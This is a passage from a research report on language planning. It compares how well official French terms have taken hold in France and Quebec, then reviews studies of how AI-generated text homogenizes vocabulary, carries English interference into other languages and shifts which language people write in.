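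The brochures listed 801 pairs of French and English terms. Neither term turned up for 350 pairs, only the English term for 97, and only the French term for 173. This left 181 usable pairs, 151 of them from telecommunications. Berthele concludes that most of the terms are marginal, at least in print. The Commission's experts name many things that few people write about.

The 173 pairs with only a French term are not necessarily complete successes. Berthele suspects that the English term in the brochure was often not the one French speakers had borrowed. For example, the brochure gave "cache memory" as the English equivalent of *antémémoire*, but people said *mémoire cache*, so he corrected that pair by hand.

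Among the usable pairs, *logiciel* ("software") was the most successful substitute. Until the mid-1970s it was no more common than "software", and in many years both were rare. By 2008 it was used about 125 times as often. *Dopage* also gained on "doping", and *cliquer* on "click". *Numériseur* became less common relative to "scanner", ending with one use for every 175 of "scanner". The frequency of *parrainer* ("to sponsor") relative to its rival hardly changed.

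Berthele fitted a statistical model to all the pairs, with a separate starting level and trend for each, and tested whether the trend changed in the years after the French term became official. If approval worked, the odds of finding the French word should have improved from that point.

Official approval had no detectable effect on usage. The general trend over the whole period was towards English (estimate −0.194, standard error 0.059). The estimated change after approval slightly favoured French (0.080), but its standard error was almost twice as large (0.153). In several of the pairs Berthele plotted, the movement towards French or English had begun before the official decision.

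He concludes that the policy may matter mainly as a symbolic assertion that French can do without foreign words. That would fit Cooper's view that governments plan language for nonlinguistic ends. But the standard error is so large that the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, so the model does not show that approval has no effect.

The general trend towards English is also less certain than it looks, because the searches did not separate the meanings of a word. The official term for "spamming" was *arrosage*, which normally means watering plants. Before the 1990s, French books often used *arrosage* in its normal sense and did not mention spam, so the official term seemed far more common than the English one. When "spamming" began to appear in print, the odds of the official term fell. In the model, this counts as a move from French to English, although no writer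 had ever used *arrosage* for spam and then stopped. Any old French word with a new official meaning can produce the same false decline. Berthele notes that only a more detailed search, probably with manual checks, could solve this problem.

He also cautions that the model assumes steady change, although several of his graphs show curves, and that a book published a year after a decision may have been written before it. He adds that other fields might give better results than sport and telecommunications.

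### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the texts studied. A newspaper can change its usage within weeks if its editors decide to, while books take years to write and stay closer to their authors' habits. Zsombok's results show that the same policy can look like a success or a failure depending on which publications are sampled. A sample of only trade publications would have made the policy look much less successful in the French press.

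Berthele's data also end in 2008, so a term approved in 2005 had only three years to show an effect, and the books published in those years may have been written earlier. *Mot-dièse* did not become official until 2013. His brochures also contained hundreds of technical terms that the public never sees, whereas Zsombok's terms include names for devices that millions of people were buying. Newspapers needed a word for the tablet, and they were writing about it constantly when *tablette* became official.

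The most important difference is that the *Le Monde* figure is a level, the share of official terms after their approval, while Berthele tested for a change in the trend. The share may be high because approval worked, or because the newspaper preferred French words anyway. An official term could easily have a high share in one newspaper and show no change in its trend at the date of approval, so the two results are compatible.

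Zsombok and Berthele agree that many of the successful words were already spreading before they became official. Zsombok thinks approval then increased their use further, but Berthele sees no sign of this in his data. Neither shows what would have happened to the same words without approval, though Zsombok's account of the successes and failures is more useful to a planner deciding which word to back.

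A better test would compare official terms with unapproved French rivals that were spreading at the same time. The language office has commissioned a study along these lines from a team in Toulouse that includes Rebeyrolle and Josselin-Leray. It tracks ten terms approved in 2014, along with their English and French competitors, year by year in newspapers and scientific texts. One of the ten is *mégadonnées*. In the office's earlier check, the press used it about as often as *données massives*, which the Commission had not chosen. If official approval had a large effect on journalists, *mégadonnées* should have been well ahead after ten years.

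## Quebec: official terms backed by workplace law

In France a private company can ignore every official term. Quebec regulates working life much more closely. Employers there must communicate with their staff in French, but the law usually lets them choose which French words to use. Official terms have done well in Quebec's newspapers and on company websites, but much less well in speech. There is little evidence that making a term compulsory increased its use.

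### What the Charter requires

In the nineteenth century, many French speakers in Quebec left the countryside to work in factories, generally owned by English speakers, where they learned the English names of tools and machine parts. *La terminologie de référence au service de la langue française au Québec* (Saint, 2013) quotes the linguist Jean-Claude Corbeil, who argued that French had words for these things but that nobody used French in such work. The provincial government founded a language office in 1961, now the Office québécois de la langue française ("the Office"), to correct and enrich the language. In 1977 the government passed the Charter of the French Language, which made French the normal language of work, education, communications, commerce and business.

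Employers must write job offers, application forms, collective agreements, notices and payslips in French, according to the Office québécois de la langue française's *Comité de francisation* (2022). The Charter also put firms with 50 or more employees through "francization", in which the Office examines how a firm uses French and certifies it once French is in general use there. Law 14 (formerly Bill 96), a June 2022 amendment, lowered the threshold to 25 employees, effective June 2025. It also made French the only "common language" of the Quebec nation, according to the Office's guide to the law. The state has set stricter rules for itself. In its *Politique linguistique de l'État* (2025), the Gouvernement du Québec tells public bodies to be models in their use of French, in the hope that the rest of society will follow.

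Francization obliges a firm to use French terminology, which need not be the Office's. The Charter gives the Office two ways to make a term official by a notice in the government gazette:

- A standardized term is compulsory in the documents and signs of the public administration, in contracts the administration signs, and in French-language teaching, training and research works that the education minister approves.
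- A recommended term is optional, even for the administration.

Most of the Office's terms have neither status. Girard, Pouliot and Duval (2021) point out in *Courriel ou email* that the Office generally just proposes a term by listing it in its online term bank, the *Grand dictionnaire terminologique*. A software company in Montreal has to write to its staff in French, but it may therefore choose its own French word for "email".

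### Before and after the official decision

By 2001 the Office had published about 275 vocabularies and glossaries but knew little about their effect. In *Implantation terminologique*, its president at the time, René (2001), brought together three studies that tried to measure that effect.

Between 1980 and 1987, a commission drew up about 275 official terms for schools and colleges, some standardized and some recommended. André Martin, a researcher at the Office, chose 25 of them and calculated how often texts from the administration and the colleges used them rather than competing terms. Pierre Auger counted the names of 30 kinds of fish and seafood in texts from 1981 to 1997.

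| Outcome | Education terms | Fish and seafood names |
|---|---|---|
| Established, but already in use beforehand | 4 | 14 |
| Established only afterwards | 7 | 8 |
| Gaining ground | 3 | – |
| Not established | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 30 |

René puts the success rate at about 27 per cent, roughly the share of terms that became established only after the official decision. This measure is harsh because it includes terms that were already in use and had little to gain. Excluding those terms, the rate is 7 out of 21 (33 per cent) for education and 8 out of 16 (50 per cent) for fish. Even these rates may overstate the Office's influence, since some of the successful terms might have spread anyway. The failures are clearer, since people went on calling Greenland halibut *turbot* and yellowtail flounder *sole*, names that René considers wrong.

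The third study, in transport, used Quirion's implantation coefficient. Of the 38 concepts found in the texts, the official term was well established for 21 and predominant for another seven. A rival term prevailed for nine, and usage was undecided for one. There were no earlier texts for comparison, so the figures don't show whether usage had changed. According to Girard and colleagues, Quirion concluded that Quebec's transport vocabulary was entirely French. If so, the rival terms that prevailed were also French, which is a success for a government worried about English, even though writers ignored the official terms in those cases.

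René admitted that 27 per cent might be a poor result for so much work. In 2001 the Office adopted a new policy on which terms to make official.

### Computer terms on company websites

Twelve years later, Saint applied Quirion's protocol to computer equipment. She chose 15 concepts, such as the mouse, the scanner and the touchscreen, and listed 156 competing terms for them, 92 French and 64 English. In May 2013 she collected 14,686 words of French-language product pages from the Canadian sites of seven multinational companies, including Apple, Dell and Microsoft.

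Five of the concepts never appeared. For six of the other ten, the companies used only the Office's term:

| Office's term | Uses | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *souris* (mouse) | 53 | 1 |
| *moniteur* (monitor) | 48 | 1 |
| *écran tactile* (touchscreen) | 12 | 1 |
| *cliquer* (to click) | 6 | 1 |
| *connecté* (online) | 1 | 1 |
| *numériseur* (scanner) | 1 | 1 |
| *pavé tactile* (touchpad) | 26 | 0.96 |
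| *écran* (screen) | 59 | 0.55 |
| *numériseur à balayage* (a type of scanner) | 0 | 0 |
| *prêt à tourner* (ready to run) | 0 | 0 |

Saint gives an overall coefficient of 0.77, which is the official terms' share of all 266 uses and so depends mostly on a few common words. The unweighted average of the ten coefficients is 0.75. The only English term was "touchpad", used once. Other French expressions, such as *prêt à l'emploi*, appeared instead of the two official terms that nobody used.

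Her result depends on how she treated product names. The sites contained many names such as "Wedge Touch Mouse", which she left out because the capital letters suggested trademarks. She then found that only "Magic Mouse" was a registered trademark in Canada. If the other 30 uses of "mouse" are counted, the coefficient of *souris* falls from 1 to 0.64 and the overall figure from 0.77 to 0.70. She also dropped "webcam" from her list because she could not tell whether to classify it as French or English.

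Saint suggests that the law partly explains this success, because it requires companies to use the Office's terms. But the Charter makes only standardized terms compulsory, and only in certain texts, which do not include a computer maker's product pages. The companies did have to offer French pages, and their translators probably looked up the terms. Several of the words would also have caught on with little official support. *Cliquer* became more common relative to "click" in Berthele's French books too, and Quebec law did not apply to most of those.

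The Office québécois de la langue française is still adding terms. Its *Impression 3D* (2025), published in January, covers more than 160 concepts in 3D printing, including *logiciel de découpe* for the software that divides a model into printable layers. The Office's recent surveys, however, are about which language people use or want, not which French words. It questioned 3,534 online shoppers about the language of shopping sites, the third most common subject of complaints to it in 2023–24, but a shop could satisfy all these customers without using any official terms.

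### Whether compulsory terms did better

If legal force helps, standardized terms should do better than recommended ones in the texts the law covers. Martin's study cannot show whether they do, because he chose mainly standardized terms with real competitors and left out recommended terms that had none.

Simply comparing compulsory terms with recommended ones would also mislead. The education commission standardized a term, making it compulsory, when it wanted to replace a deeply rooted rival, as when it chose *année scolaire* over *année académique* ("academic year"). It often recommended a term merely to clarify its meaning. Compulsory terms therefore tended to start with the harder task, and could do worse than recommended ones even if the law helped them. But the commission also standardized some words that everybody already used, such as *cégépien*, a student at one of Quebec's public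 colleges. Including many such words in the comparison would make compulsion look effective even though it hadn't changed their use.

Even so, 11 of Martin's 25 terms had not caught on, a poor result for a list of mostly compulsory words. Even legislators did not always comply. The commission had decided that college students were *élèves*, a word for pupils, but people objected strongly, and the 1993 law on colleges called them *étudiants*. In group interviews in 1997, people who wrote official documents for colleges knew little of the official vocabulary and felt that their readers' habits limited which terms they could introduce. The colleges were in any case exempt from having to use it. Terminologists from the Office had also helped draft a collective agreement in education, but apparently did not get the results they expected.

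Feminine job titles spread in Quebec without any legal obligation. Until the mid-1970s, workplaces used masculine titles even for women. In surveys from 1998 that René reports, more than three quarters of the firms and public bodies generally used feminine titles for women, in both speech and writing. Among French-speaking workers, 74 per cent said that a woman in their job, or an equivalent one, had a feminine title. René attributes this to a social movement, and to feminists and advisers at the Office who kept explaining the new forms. Few other terms have a movement behind them, so the Office could hardly repeat this success with terms such as fish names. Still, the case shows that new vocabulary can reach most workplaces without compulsion.

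A better test would follow the same standardized term in ministries and school boards, which had to use it, and in universities, which did not have to. If the gap in usage widened soon after the notice, the obligation would probably be the reason. Without such a test, René's own view seems the most reasonable: standardizing a term has little effect unless the Office also makes it known and gives people a reason to like it.

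### Car words in garages and classrooms

Cars are one of the fields in which the Office has worked hardest to spread its terms. It began work on these terms in the 1960s, and later sent posters to garages and ran campaigns for mechanics. Because of this effort, Etommy (2020) returned to the terms in *De la terminologie à la socioterminologie*, more than forty years after the Office published its first car vocabulary.

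In June 1999 it surveyed 987 people who had taken a car to a garage. Fifty-seven per cent said that all the technical terms on their invoice were in French, but only 35 per cent said the same of their conversation with the mechanic. These figures rely on customers' recollections, but the gap is what one would expect from the Charter, which gives customers a right to service in French. A garage can meet that requirement with a French invoice and a mechanic who speaks French but uses English terms such as "muffler".

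A later study, *Le vocabulaire français au travail* (Maurais, 2008), drew on interviews with 376 people in the Montreal area in early 2006. Participants named the objects in 20 pictures, mostly of car parts, gave any other word they knew for each object, and said which they used most.

| Group | People | Gave the standard French term | Said they used it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | 85 | 67% | 60% |
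| Customer service clerks | 67 | 72% | 58% |
| Parts clerks | 58 | 72% | 43% |
| Mechanics | 69 | 69% | 38% |
| Technical students | 97 | 60% | 34% |

Mechanics knew the French terms about as well as salespeople did, but used them much less. When the interviewers asked for the French word for "clutch", 81 per cent of the mechanics gave *embrayage*. But only 28 per cent of those who named the clutch pedal in the picture said they normally used the standard French term for it, so teaching mechanics more French terms would probably change little.

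The salespeople's answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When shown a picture of a tow truck, under 3 per cent said *dépanneuse* was their usual word. When they had to choose between *dépanneuse* and the English "towing", 45 per cent chose *dépanneuse*. The second question ruled out other answers and may have reminded them which word they were supposed to prefer.

The students' answers showed that they already used fewer French terms than the mechanics, although planners had commonly believed that young people learned French terms at school and lost them on the job. Stanley Aléong's team had already found an explanation in 1981, when it studied three technical schools. Official programmes and state exams required the Office's terms, but every teacher also taught the English ones, and most of the manuals were in English. Teachers and professionals found the official vocabulary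 obscure and incomplete, and students saw the popular terms as a sign of belonging to the trade.

Quirion reviewed nine Quebec studies from 1979 to 1992 and found the same influence of social groups in most of them. In a Montreal brewery, middle managers used standard French terms with their superiors and trade slang with the workers below them, and some employees feared that new terms would slow production. In a separate study of companies, respondents favoured French terms much more when they thought the change came from the company than when they thought outsiders had imposed it. This is a problem for any language office, though a law that makes companies run their own francization may partly avoid it.

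### Why Quebec uses more official terms than France

The clearest comparison comes from a 2014 study by Vincent, summarized by Girard and colleagues. It found that English words predominated in the media in France, whereas *courriel*, *clavardage* ("online chat") and *baladodiffusion* ("podcast") were generally more common than their rivals in the Quebec press. *Baladodiffusion* became official in France too, but newspapers there hardly ever use it, so official status alone cannot explain the difference. These three words are among the Office's best-known successes, however, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

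Saint's Quebec figures come from her master's thesis, *L’impact sur l’usage des recommandations officielles de la France et du Québec* (2013), for which she designed a closer comparison. She counted terms for the same 15 concepts on websites for France and Quebec, using only companies that sold the same products in both places and had translated their pages separately for each. This controls for differences in subject and manufacturer, but not for differences in what each public expects to read. She concludes that the two language policies may influence how much each government affects usage.

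At most, the Charter contributed indirectly to the newspaper results, because no law makes journalists in either place use official terms. Companies that must produce French documents need translators and editors, and the Office relied on them to spread its terms. A journalist in Montreal may then read *courriel* in press releases and bank letters, while one in Paris reads "mail". This is plausible, but nobody has traced a word from the Office through company documents to a newspaper.

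Being surrounded by English could either hurt or help the use of French terms. In 2023, 40 per cent of Quebec firms looked for English skills when hiring, according to the Office québécois de la langue française's *Au Québec, 40 % des entreprises recherchent des personnes ayant des compétences* (2025). Workers who use English every day can easily recall the English word, which should make them less likely to use the French one. But constant contact with English also makes it look like a threat, which gives people a reason, perhaps absent in Paris, to avoid English words. Bilingualism alone therefore explains little, because its effect depends on attitudes.

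Attitudes seem the most likely direct cause. In a 1998 survey of 1,591 French speakers, 79 per cent agreed that the Office should decide which of several competing terms is most appropriate. In 2004, 60 per cent of people in the Montreal and Quebec City areas wanted to remove English words from Quebec French, ranging from 71 per cent of those aged 55 and over to 38 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. If the younger group kept its views, the Office has since lost some of its support. Support for the principle also does not guarantee support for a particular word. When the Office proposed *cuisinomane* for "foodie", 36 per cent of the comments Saint collected on Twitter were negative and 24 per cent were favourable.

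Much of Quebec's lead may also be limited to edited writing. Girard and colleagues tested speech by asking 32 Quebecers to describe pictures in online interviews. Each person saw pictures of five of the 20 things for which the Office had proposed a term, mixed with 15 unrelated pictures to hide the purpose. Of 132 spontaneous answers, 58 per cent were anglicisms and only 8 per cent were the Office's preferred term. Another 4 per cent were other terms the Office accepts, and 21 per cent were French expressions of the speaker's own. In the remaining 8 per cent, speakers gave two versions, as when one said "popsicles", paused, and changed it to *sucettes glacées*.

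The test was hard for the Office because the researchers picked only terms with a competing English term in common use, and counted brand names such as "Post-it" and translated English phrases as anglicisms. But the list also included *courriel* and *baladodiffusion*, and the overall result is far from the 0.77 that Saint found on company websites. Showing the same pictures to people in France would be a simple way to find out whether Quebecers also use more official terms when they speak.

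## What AI-generated text does to vocabulary

Language offices in Turkey, France and Quebec had to win over people who picked their own words, or editors who picked for them. Someone who drafts an email with a language model lets the model pick many of the words. Critics say that this homogenizes language, but they use the word for several different changes:

- Writers of the same language become more alike.
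- Text in other languages takes on English words, phrasing or structure. When this happens in text written by a model, it is English interference.
- People write in English instead of their own language.

Homogenization in the strict sense is a measured fall in the variety of wording across writers, or a shift of one language's wording toward another's. Switching to English is a separate change. A remedy for one of these three changes may do nothing about the other two. A term bank can offer a French replacement for an English loanword, but it cannot make French writers differ from one another, and it is little use to a Norwegian student who writes her thesis in English.

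There is fairly good evidence that people's English writing becomes more alike while they use a language model. The evidence on interference from English is mixed, and there is very little on whether chatbots make people switch languages.

### Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The other 53 wrote without suggestions.

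The researchers used another model to turn each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that essays with similar meanings get similar lists. They then scored every pair of essays on the same topic for similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The table gives this and the other increases as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

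| Essays compared | Increase in similarity (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians, when all used AI | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans, when all used AI | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, when all used AI | 0.44 |
| Indians with Americans, when only the Indians used AI | 0.22 |
| Indians with Americans, when only the Americans used AI | 0.12 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that AI pulls Indians toward American style more than it pulls Americans toward Indian style. This is plausible, since the model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. But both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty. The comparison between the two countries uses 6,960 pairs of essays from only 118 people, and the tests treat every pair as a separate observation even though each essay appears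 in dozens of pairs.

A simpler test was whether software could tell an Indian's essay from an American's. It was right for 90.6 per cent of essays written without AI and 83.5 per cent of those written with it. For the email, which gave writers no reason to mention Indian food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. That is only slightly better than guessing "Indian" every time, which would have been right for 55 per cent of the emails written with AI. Better grammar does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

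The essays written with AI also had less detail. An Indian writer who didn't use AI described Malabar biryani, served with nutmeg, raita and a date chutney, while one who used AI praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". Accounts of the festival of Diwali written with AI mentioned family gatherings and happiness instead of the worship of the goddess Laxmi. The researchers chose these examples, but the examples are consistent with the scores.

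Much of the convergence arose because the same model wrote about half of the text (53 per cent of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'). Nobody tested how the participants wrote after the suggestions stopped. Everyone wrote in English, so the experiment provides no evidence about writing in Hindi or Tamil.

It also shows why variety within a text is a poor measure of homogenization. With AI, the Indian writers used a wider range of words per essay, reaching the American level, while their essays became more similar to everyone else's. Other comparisons find that AI reduces the variety within a text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), the human-written papers tended to have a more varied vocabulary than versions a model had edited, though not on every measure.

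Models may influence the vocabulary of non-native English writers more than that of native speakers. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), non-native speakers use models more for scientific writing, and the models probably steer them toward American English because so much of the training text is American. The experiment with Indian writers is consistent with this argument, but it compared their essays with Americans' essays and did not count American words or spellings.

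### Chatbot words in research papers and podcasts

Researchers have also tracked the words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "underscore". *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million research papers from 2015 to 2025 and tested whether each word's trend changed in 2022. It found that 796 words surged, including "establish" and "underscore", and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose and then dropped.

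The affected words make up about 7 per cent of the words Bekkerman and colleagues tested, which is not negligible. They call these words a negligible part of the vocabulary because the papers contain tens of millions of different words, but most of those must be names, rare technical terms and misprints. They are right that most common words show no detectable break.

The spread of a word that chatbots favour does not by itself make writers more alike. Suppose 95 per cent of writers would use "explore" in a given sentence and 5 per cent would use "delve into". Two writers picked at random would then make the same choice about 90 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If chatbots raise the share of "delve into" to 20 per cent, that figure drops to 68 per cent, so the wording becomes more varied. Variety would fall below its original level only if the share of "delve into" rose above 95 per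 cent.

Comparing whole papers is therefore better. Bekkerman and colleagues also did this, measuring how much vocabulary two randomly chosen papers share. The overlap did not change in mathematics or physics. In computer science it had been growing steadily since well before chatbots. In the health and life sciences it grew faster after 2022, but much of this came from standard paragraphs about licences and authors' roles. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases from their count of technical terms, most of the change disappeared. They did not correct their count of all words in the same way, so general wording in biomedicine may still have converged.

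A word in a paper may have come straight from a model, so it doesn't necessarily show that the author has adopted it. Speech is a better test. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 English-language podcast episodes that software had classed as unscripted. The study's latest version covers podcasts up to April 2026. For each word ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They did this by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

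Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than expected (95% confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, with none in sports. But by the last months of the study, "delve" had fallen to 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology and 35 per cent below it in a general sample. People had learned to recognise it as a chatbot word, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common than expected.

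Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

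This should encourage language offices as well as worry them, since a chatbot that consistently used an official term might pass it on in the same way. But the experiment is far from showing that, because the participants already knew both words, had no reason to prefer either, and were tested minutes after the game. Montreal mechanics also knew *embrayage*, the standard French term, but most did not normally use it.

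### English inside a multilingual model

There is good reason to suspect that models carry English patterns into other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese.

In one test, the researchers gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French *fleur* ("flower"), and had it supply the Chinese word. The model processes text in a series of layers, 80 in the largest version, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next word. The researchers converted the output of every layer this way to see which word the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

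Across many such prompts, no relevant word was likely in the first 40 layers. From layers 41 to 70, the English word was the most probable, even though the prompts contained no English. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involved no translation.

Wendler and colleagues think the model processes abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than working in English and then translating. They base this on the finding that much of the information in the middle layers has no direct bearing on the next word in any language.

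The test also does not show that the detour affects what readers see. Each prompt had one correct answer, so the test could not reveal interference, which would appear where Chinese offers several acceptable wordings and the model picks the one closest to English. Llama 2 is also an old model, though a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues found a similar detour, which was stronger in models trained on less diverse text.

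English patterns could also come from translated text in the training data. Much of the French or German text online is translated from English, and a model trained on it will imitate translations. Fine-tuning may add to the effect. If the people who rate a model's answers mostly read English, the model may learn to favor certain English words and their equivalents in other languages.

### Measuring English interference

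The most direct method is to have people mark the errors, as Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux (2024) did in *Exploratory Study on the Impact of English Bias* with Dutch and French text from several models. On average, 16 per cent of the errors and oddities had a clear link to English. A model fine-tuned on Dutch had fewer language problems, and a more detailed prompt also helped.

The 16 per cent is a share of the errors, so it does not show how much English influence a reader would find in the text. If a newer model made half as many errors of every kind, the share would still be 16 per cent, but the text would contain half as much English influence. For the same reason, a later study could find a higher percentage in a better model.

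Another method compares the vocabulary and grammar of model text with those of human text. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024), models came closer to human vocabulary in English than in French or Chinese. Llama 3.1's sentences showed the influence of English structure, more noticeably in Chinese than in French. Models from the French company Mistral wrote more natural French, probably because they were trained on more text originally written in French.

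The 2024 results are now dated, and the most detailed newer measurement is in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026). "Translationese" is the trace that translation leaves in a text even when every sentence is correct. In speeches from the European Parliament, for example, *auch* ("also") is a sign of original German and *äußerst* ("extremely") of a translation. The researchers trained software on such speeches until it could tell originals from translations more than 99 per cent of the time in German, Spanish and Greek. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 write speeches, and asked native speakers to judge some of the sentences.

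| Model text | Software classed as translated | Native speaker classed as translated |
|---|---|---|
| German, Gemini | 60.2% | 0% |
| German, Llama | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Spanish, Gemini | 56.6% | 28.6% |
| Spanish, Llama | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Valentini and colleagues think the models have learned to avoid the odd words that people notice, probably because human raters penalised those words, but still use common words at the wrong rates. In German, the models rarely used *äußerst* ("extremely"), which was also rare in original speeches, but their use of *auch* ("also") was closer to that of translators.

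This is the best evidence that newer models sound more natural to readers, but it is weak. Each language had only one reader, who was a co-author, and the percentages suggest that they judged only seven or eight sentences from each model. The software analyzed passages of up to about 2,000 tokens, but the readers saw single sentences, from which nobody can tell that *auch* is too rare.

The software's scores may be too high. The models had to continue an opening sentence in the same style, and that sentence seems to have been machine-translated from English. Neither model is still current.

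The models produced less translationese in Greek and in Pashto, which has far less digital text, than in German and Spanish. If translationese arose mainly because models work through English, the languages with the least training text should show the most of it. The result fits better with the explanation that models imitate translations, since there are probably more of these in German and Spanish. But the Pashto test used encyclopedia articles instead of speeches, and its software was less accurate, so Valentini and colleagues rightly leave the cause open.

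None of these measures specifically covers the words that language offices try to replace. *QFrCoLA* (2025), a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in Quebec French, comes closer. Language models classified the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable and did worst on those with anglicisms, probably because such wording is common in their training text. A model that classifies an anglicism as acceptable will probably not avoid it when writing, though the test did not measure this.

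Language models also make mistakes with specialised terms. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) cites research in which several models mixed up regional variants of German terms and invented others. Terminologists now use models to draft definitions and suggest equivalents, so such mistakes could end up in term banks unless someone checks the models' output.

### The same favourites in 34 languages

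All these studies looked at what models write. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) examined whether human-published text is changing too. He took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 and gave the first half of each to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to complete. He compared the model's endings with the real ones to find the 20 words it overused most in each language, then counted those words in real news from before and after ChatGPT appeared.

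From 2020–21 to 2023–24, the overused words became 15.1 per cent more frequent on average, while comparison words became 4.5 per cent less frequent. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages, including Romanian (88.9 per cent), German (70.8 per cent) and English (25.5 per cent), and less frequent in eight.

The words the model overused also had similar meanings across languages. In 24 of the 34 languages, the 200 most overused words included verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight", such as German *betonen*, Spanish *enfatizar* and Turkish *vurgula-*. A journalist who writes *betonen* more often is using an ordinary German word, so a count of anglicisms would miss the change. So would an implantation coefficient, which covers only concepts that have an official term. If chatbots are making languages more alike in this way, the usual tools of language planning will not detect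 it.

Juzek stresses that his results are correlational and do not show that languages are already becoming more similar. The mix of news sites in his collection changed from year to year, and he could not correct for this. Many of the words had also been rising slowly before ChatGPT. Models from different companies favour partly different words. The rankings for GPT-4.1 mini and a Gemini model agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.46). If people use a wider range of models, the pressure toward any one set of words may weaken.

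Korean was one of the languages in which use of the overused words fell, by 22.2 per cent. This may only be because Juzek's data ended too early. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) studied 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026, and found no change in 2023 but a clear one from late 2024. By 2026, *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4 per cent of abstracts, compared with the 5.3 per cent expected from the earlier trend. Plain expressions such as *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to a quarter of their expected frequency.

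Using all the unusually frequent words, Lee estimates that at least 33 per cent of the 2026 abstracts had passed through a language model. But some of those words may reflect new research topics. Counting only the words that three language models all labelled as stylistic lowers the minimum to 14.7 per cent, which is still a large share for a change that began two years earlier.

The Korean abstracts became more formal, but they do not seem to be turning into translated English. Lee found that typical signs of translation became rarer as the chatbot words became more common. The shift also appeared, though more weakly, in articles whose English abstracts showed no sign of a chatbot. These findings are evidence that Korean writers are picking up the same habits, and some evidence against English interference.

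No study found for this report shows a lasting change in a whole language other than English. Juzek's and Lee's studies come closest, but Juzek's covers only news up to 2024, and Lee's covers only abstracts, which are the most polished part of a paper and the part an author is most likely to run through a model. Neither covers speech. The particular words that models favour may not last either. Lee found that these words changed between 2025 and 2026, as new models replaced old ones, and the Korean figures levelled off in mid-2026 after rising.

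Anyone who finds such a change will have to separate it from older English influence. *Anglicisms in the Nordic Languages* (Gottlieb, 2026) cites research from 2020 in which a major part of the new words in the Nordic languages were already based on English. *English sneaks its way into Norwegian grammar* (Norwegian SciTech News) describes doctoral student Sunde's recordings of Norwegians playing Counter-Strike, who used a great deal of English even with one another. English can also affect grammar, as in a Norwegian recipe where the instruction to let the butter cool omits the reflexive *seg* ("itself"), which English does not need.

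### Writing in English instead

A language can also decline without any change in its vocabulary if people stop writing in it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares the share of AI users in each country who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share of users was generally higher in Asia, Oceania and Africa, and generally lower in Europe and the Americas.

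The European result is more informative than the African and Asian ones. Early users of AI were probably better educated than average, and so more likely to know English. That alone could explain the high figures in Africa and Asia, even if nobody there switched languages because of AI. The same bias should have raised the figure in Europe, yet many people there who could have used English evidently did not.

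*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found a similar pattern in Italy, where 95 per cent of the chatbot users surveyed said they used Italian and 52 per cent said they also used English. The share using English was 56.5 per cent among graduates and 38.2 per cent among others. Users often kept English for work and Italian for private matters, and some thought that questions in English got more reliable answers, especially for generating images. If they are right, better models for Italian would remove one reason to use English. But a person who types a question in English may still write the final report in Italian, so these figures are weak evidence about the language of published text.

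The chatbot's design may also affect which language people use. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao and Aruba, who use four languages in daily life, mostly wrote to the chatbot in English. But the chatbot had opened in English, and people tend to answer in the language in which they are addressed. *Beyond Bilingual* suggests varying the opening language in a future study. That experiment would be easy to run, and the result would interest any government that puts a chatbot on its website.

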